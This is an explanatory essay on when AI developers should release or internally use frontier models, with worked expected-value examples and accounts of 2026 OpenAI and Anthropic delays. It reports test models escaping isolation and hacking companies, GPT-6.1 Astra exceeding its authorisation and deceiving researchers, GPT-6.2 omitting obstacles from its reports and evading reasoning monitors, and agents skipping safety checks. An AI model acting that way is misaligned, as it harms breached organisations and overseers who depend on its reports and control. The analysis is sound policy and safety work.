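Using an AI system internally is also a commitment, even if the decision to release it is put off. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during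 a test of its cyber skills. These breaches all happened during testing, so not releasing the models wouldn't have prevented them.

A thief who copies the weights of an internal model could publish them, which would turn internal use into public release. For such reasons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally. Regulators could block either step under his proposal, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

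### A worked release decision

Suppose a full release is worth +1 if the system is safe and −100 if it is unsafe, and holding it back is worth 0. All the numbers in this example are invented. The action threshold is 100 / 101, so the developer should release the system only if it is more than 99.0 percent likely to be safe.

In the earlier testing example, a 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe fell to 2.3 percent after it passed a weaker test, and to 0.66 percent after a better one that is harder to game. The expected value of release is then:

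- after passing the weaker test: 0.977 − 2.28 = −1.30, so hold
- after passing the better test: 0.993 − 0.66 = +0.33, so release

The system has about a 90 percent chance of passing the better test, so running that test and releasing the system if it passes is worth 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.30 of the benefit of a safe release. The weaker test is worth nothing here because the developer would hold the system back whatever the result. Replacing the weaker test with the better one is therefore worth about 0.30, and the developer should do it only if the expense and the losses from delay total no more than that.

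If the system would be equally useful every month for a year, until a successor replaced it, that limit would be about four months, and the better test would be worth waiting for if it took less time than that. Adding a disguised test to the weaker one would be worth even more. If the disguised test catches nine in ten of the systems that game the weaker one, the two together are worth about 0.68.

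But the decision depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured, the harm from releasing an unsafe system and the probability, before testing, that the system is unsafe. The table shows how large the harm can be, as a multiple of the benefit, before the developer should hold back a system that passed the test.

| Chance that the system is unsafe before the test | Largest acceptable harm after the weaker test | Largest acceptable harm after the better test |
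|---|---|---|
| 2% | 233 | 815 |
| 5% | 90 | 316 |
| 10% | 43 | 150 |
| 20% | 19 | 67 |

With a harm of 100, a manager who starts at 5 percent should release after the better test, and one who starts at 20 percent should not, even though both have seen the same result. If both start at 10 percent but disagree about whether the harm would be 100 or 300, they will also disagree about release. Measuring more accurately how often the system misbehaves in tests won't resolve either dispute.

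The developer may be able to avoid the dispute by releasing the system in stages. Suppose the system has passed only the weaker test, and the developer gives it to selected customers for a month. Few people use it and the developer can withdraw it, so this step is worth +0.05 if the system is safe and −1 if it isn't. The step is worth taking if the system is more than 95.2 percent likely to be safe, and the likelihood is 97.7 percent. If the month would expose 80 percent of unsafe systems, a month without trouble lowers the risk to 0.47 percent, which is low enough for a full release. Even if the delay loses a twelfth of the full release's benefit, the plan is worth about 0.47, compared with 0 for holding the system back.

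The full release is justified only if the month with trusted customers would expose at least 61 percent of unsafe systems. It might expose far fewer if the danger is that someone will use the system to build a weapon, because trusted customers won't try to build one.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Some developers decide in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it hadn't determined whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models. The protections included filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

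OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level.

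A company might have reason to add safeguards before it is sure that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose a model with the capability would cause 10 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 9 of them. Safeguards would also block some legitimate scientists, causing 0.1 units of harm whether or not the model has the capability. They are worth adding if the chance that the model has it is above 0.1 / 9, or about 1.1 percent.

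With the safeguards in place, a release is worth 0.9 if the model lacks the capability and −0.1 if it has it, so the developer should cancel the release only if the chance that the model has the capability is above 90 percent. If the safeguards prevent only 5 of the 10 units of harm, that threshold falls to 18 percent. Once a developer has decided to add safeguards, the most important question is therefore how well they work.

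The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't help answer that question because it covers both a 2 percent chance and a 60 percent chance. Either would justify the safeguards in this example, but if the safeguards were only half effective, a 60 percent chance would also justify cancelling the release.

OpenAI may still release a model that it designates Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and is the first model OpenAI has released that is High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes, describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. But OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around safeguards, and responded by adjusting what the model refuses. In some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors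 that read its written reasoning. These findings bear more directly on whether the release was safe than the designations do.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. In a statement reported by CBS News, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation, or in how it told users about the work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a harsher account from the Wall Street Journal, in which the model disregarded instructions during internal tests and tried to deceive researchers.

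Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence makes a model more useful when it runs into a software bug, but more dangerous when the obstacle is that the user hasn't given permission. The same training change could therefore increase both the benefit and the harm of releasing a model.

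OpenAI's other products made it easier to hold GPT-6.1 back. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the benefit of releasing GPT-6.1 would have been only its improvement over Astra. In the worked example, cutting the benefit from 1 to 0.2 while leaving the harm at 100 raises the threshold for release from 99.0 to 99.8 percent.

GPT-6.2 followed seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most tests of alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

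That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than the shelved one, since the card compares it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. But to check whether OpenAI kept to its standard, an outsider would need results for all three models on the same test and the score that standard required. thezvi is more pessimistic about the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor's scores has probably gotten worse.

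### Anthropic's delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed new laws for frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had postponed the start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It was putting off building the model, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents this as a delayed release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the company's existing models stayed on sale.

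Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

Amodei cited no failed test or incident as the reason for the training delay, and said the company was holding itself to a higher standard. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. One reason for urgency may be the company's faster pace of development. KTVU reported that the research group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.

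The company is using this delay to reduce the risk rather than to measure it, so the value of information is the wrong measure of whether the delay is worthwhile. Suppose six weeks of work lowers the chance that the system in the worked example is unsafe from 10 to 5 percent. The value of running the better test and releasing the system if it passes then rises from 0.30 to 0.64. Six weeks is about an eighth of a one-year useful life, so the delay loses roughly 0.11, much less than the 0.34 gained. If the work lowers the chance only to 9 percent, the gain is about 0.07 and the delay isn't worthwhile.

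It makes sense to do security work before training, because a thief can steal weights as soon as they exist. Alignment work is harder to do early, since some faults may appear only in the finished model. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require a staged approach to internal use, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful.

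Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. The post accepts that some delay probably took place, because a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences.

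*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Reviewers can later check whether the company kept to that condition only if it wrote down beforehand what progress would satisfy it.

### The cost of waiting, and who bears it

The worked example gives holding back a value of 0, but people may lose something when a useful system arrives late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, but he still argues for slower progress because he thinks building AI too fast would be reckless. A developer that waits also misses the direct evidence that comes only from real use.

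Competition is the other common argument against waiting. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei calls a complete pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

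Whether a rival's plans justify a release depends on whether the release would replace the rival's system or add to it. Suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. With the same payoffs, that release has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05. If a developer could replace it with its own system, which has a 2.3 percent risk and an expected value of −1.30, it should do so. But if customers would use both, the second release adds 1.30 of expected loss. The loss could be larger if the rival responds by rushing its next model.

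Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company with good safety practices leads others to adopt them. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that spreading better safety practices this way isn't worth speeding up the field if the practices at the top are still inadequate, as he thinks they are. He also says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

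The strongest reason not to leave the decision to the developer is that its payoffs differ from everyone else's. Suppose a safe release has a total benefit of 1, of which the developer receives a fifth, and the developer would lose at most 1 from an unsafe release, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The developer then gains on average from releasing a system if the probability that it is safe is above 1 / 1.2, or 83 percent, while the threshold for society is 99.0 percent. It would therefore profit on average from releasing an untested system with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe.

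Legal liability would bring the two thresholds closer, but bankruptcy limits how much a company can pay. Amodei and thezvi both want companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, but think liability isn't enough by itself. Amodei would add independent audits, and would place evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. thezvi supports these measures too, but expects that a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and thinks evaluators haven't yet received the full access companies promised.

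Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to how much commercial pressure the company faced in November. The shares had begun trading on 19 November and rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, but some of it may have come from index funds, which Tech Trenches notes had to buy the shares that day.

### Models of when to release

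In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly society, rather than one company, should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. Firms in different sectors can adopt it, and if a disaster happens, some may be unable to switch back. Because society learns about the danger over time, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as the danger comes to seem less likely. Firms left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

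One surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption if the damage from misuse grows with the technology's productivity. The benefits would be larger, but so would society's losses if it were already committed to the technology when a disaster happened. The argument for going slowly is weaker if society learns about the danger mainly by using the technology, because it would then learn little by waiting.

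The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to accept the risk of launching in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper is about AI far more capable than people, and it counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They will die anyway, so Bostrom compares building such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but might live about 1,400 if the system worked and medicine kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. The gain is then 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the usual threshold formula gives 40 / 1,400, or about 3 percent. On these assumptions, launching the system is better than never launching it if its chance of being safe is higher than that.

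Launching later may be better still. As a rough illustration, about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and a year's delay would deprive them of a longer life. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models also account for progress in safety, the quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system.

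Bostrom's most important assumption, which he makes deliberately, is that only the interests of people alive today count. If future generations counted too, the loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far greater than 40 years per person alive today, and waiting many years for a small reduction in risk could be justified. His result also assumes that the system could greatly extend life, so it has little bearing on whether to release a better coding assistant.

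### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

An executive can approve a release on the basis of a safety case she doesn't understand, particularly if she is in a hurry and an AI system wrote much of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that she first show that she understands four things:

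- the decision and its context
- why she framed the decision that way
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the argument that it is safe

She should be able to explain each one, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also writes down what she doesn't understand and whether that matters.

The researchers tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They considered the danger of *scheming*, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. The framing step could matter a lot in practice, because an executive who asks only "release or not?" may never consider a limited release.

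The trial also showed that a company like RobotCorp would need a safety case for the underlying model, and developers don't currently provide one. But the researchers were testing their own method and played the roles themselves. They also designed tests of the executive's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unclear whether passing them would lead to better decisions.

### Letting the system make decisions

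Releasing an AI agent also means letting it make decisions for its users. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a person should accept this depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the choices and situations open to it. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

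A person who would let the system make any decision at all must trust its beliefs completely if the two share the same values. Whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect that too. If their values may differ, she must also agree with its preference between any two actions once she learns what it believes and wants. Few people could honestly say they trust any adviser, human or artificial, this much.

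Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance of rain and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. An adviser will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks his forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. She should let him decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever it costs. At 90 cents, he would refuse it even when he says 60, which would make her sure of rain, but without his forecast she would have refused it too.

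A developer that knows its AI system is imperfectly aligned can sometimes justify a narrow release when it couldn't justify a broad one. Suppose a shop gains 70 a day when its staff handle refunds, and would gain 90 with an AI agent that closes cases a little too readily. The shop should use the agent. But if the agent could also set prices, and this brought a 1 percent chance each day of losing 5,000, its expected gain would fall to 40 a day and the staff would be the better choice, even though the agent's values and accuracy were the same.

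An agent that acts for people should also check whether its actions are safe. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models 900 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. In each scenario, the model could deploy a system immediately or first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting scored 0, the same payoffs as in the invented raid.

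| Model | Inspected the evidence | When a problem was 10% likely | When a problem was 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% | 53% |

The models responded strongly to how serious a possible problem was. For example, o3 inspected in 15 percent of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89 percent when it was severe. The models responded much less to how likely the problem was, although they appealed to expected value in nearly all their explanations.

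By their own arithmetic, the models should have responded more to the higher chance of a problem. If every problem led to a failure, inspecting would save 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent. Inspecting deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points in most scenarios, so a model maximising its score would have inspected only at the two smallest deductions when the chance was 10 percent, and at all four when it was 70 percent. Its inspection rate would have risen by 50 percentage points, but no model's rose by more than 21. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, since a minor problem might not cause a failure.

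In a smaller experiment, models inspected much less often when inspecting lost them points. All four always inspected when it lost them nothing and created no further duties. When it lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 72 percent for Opus 4.8 and to between 18 and 33 percent for the others. Tafveez had chosen some of these scenarios because models often skipped the evidence in them, so the rates may not apply more widely. But a company that lets an agent deploy software can avoid the problem by ensuring that running the safety check loses the agent nothing, or by not letting the agent skip it.
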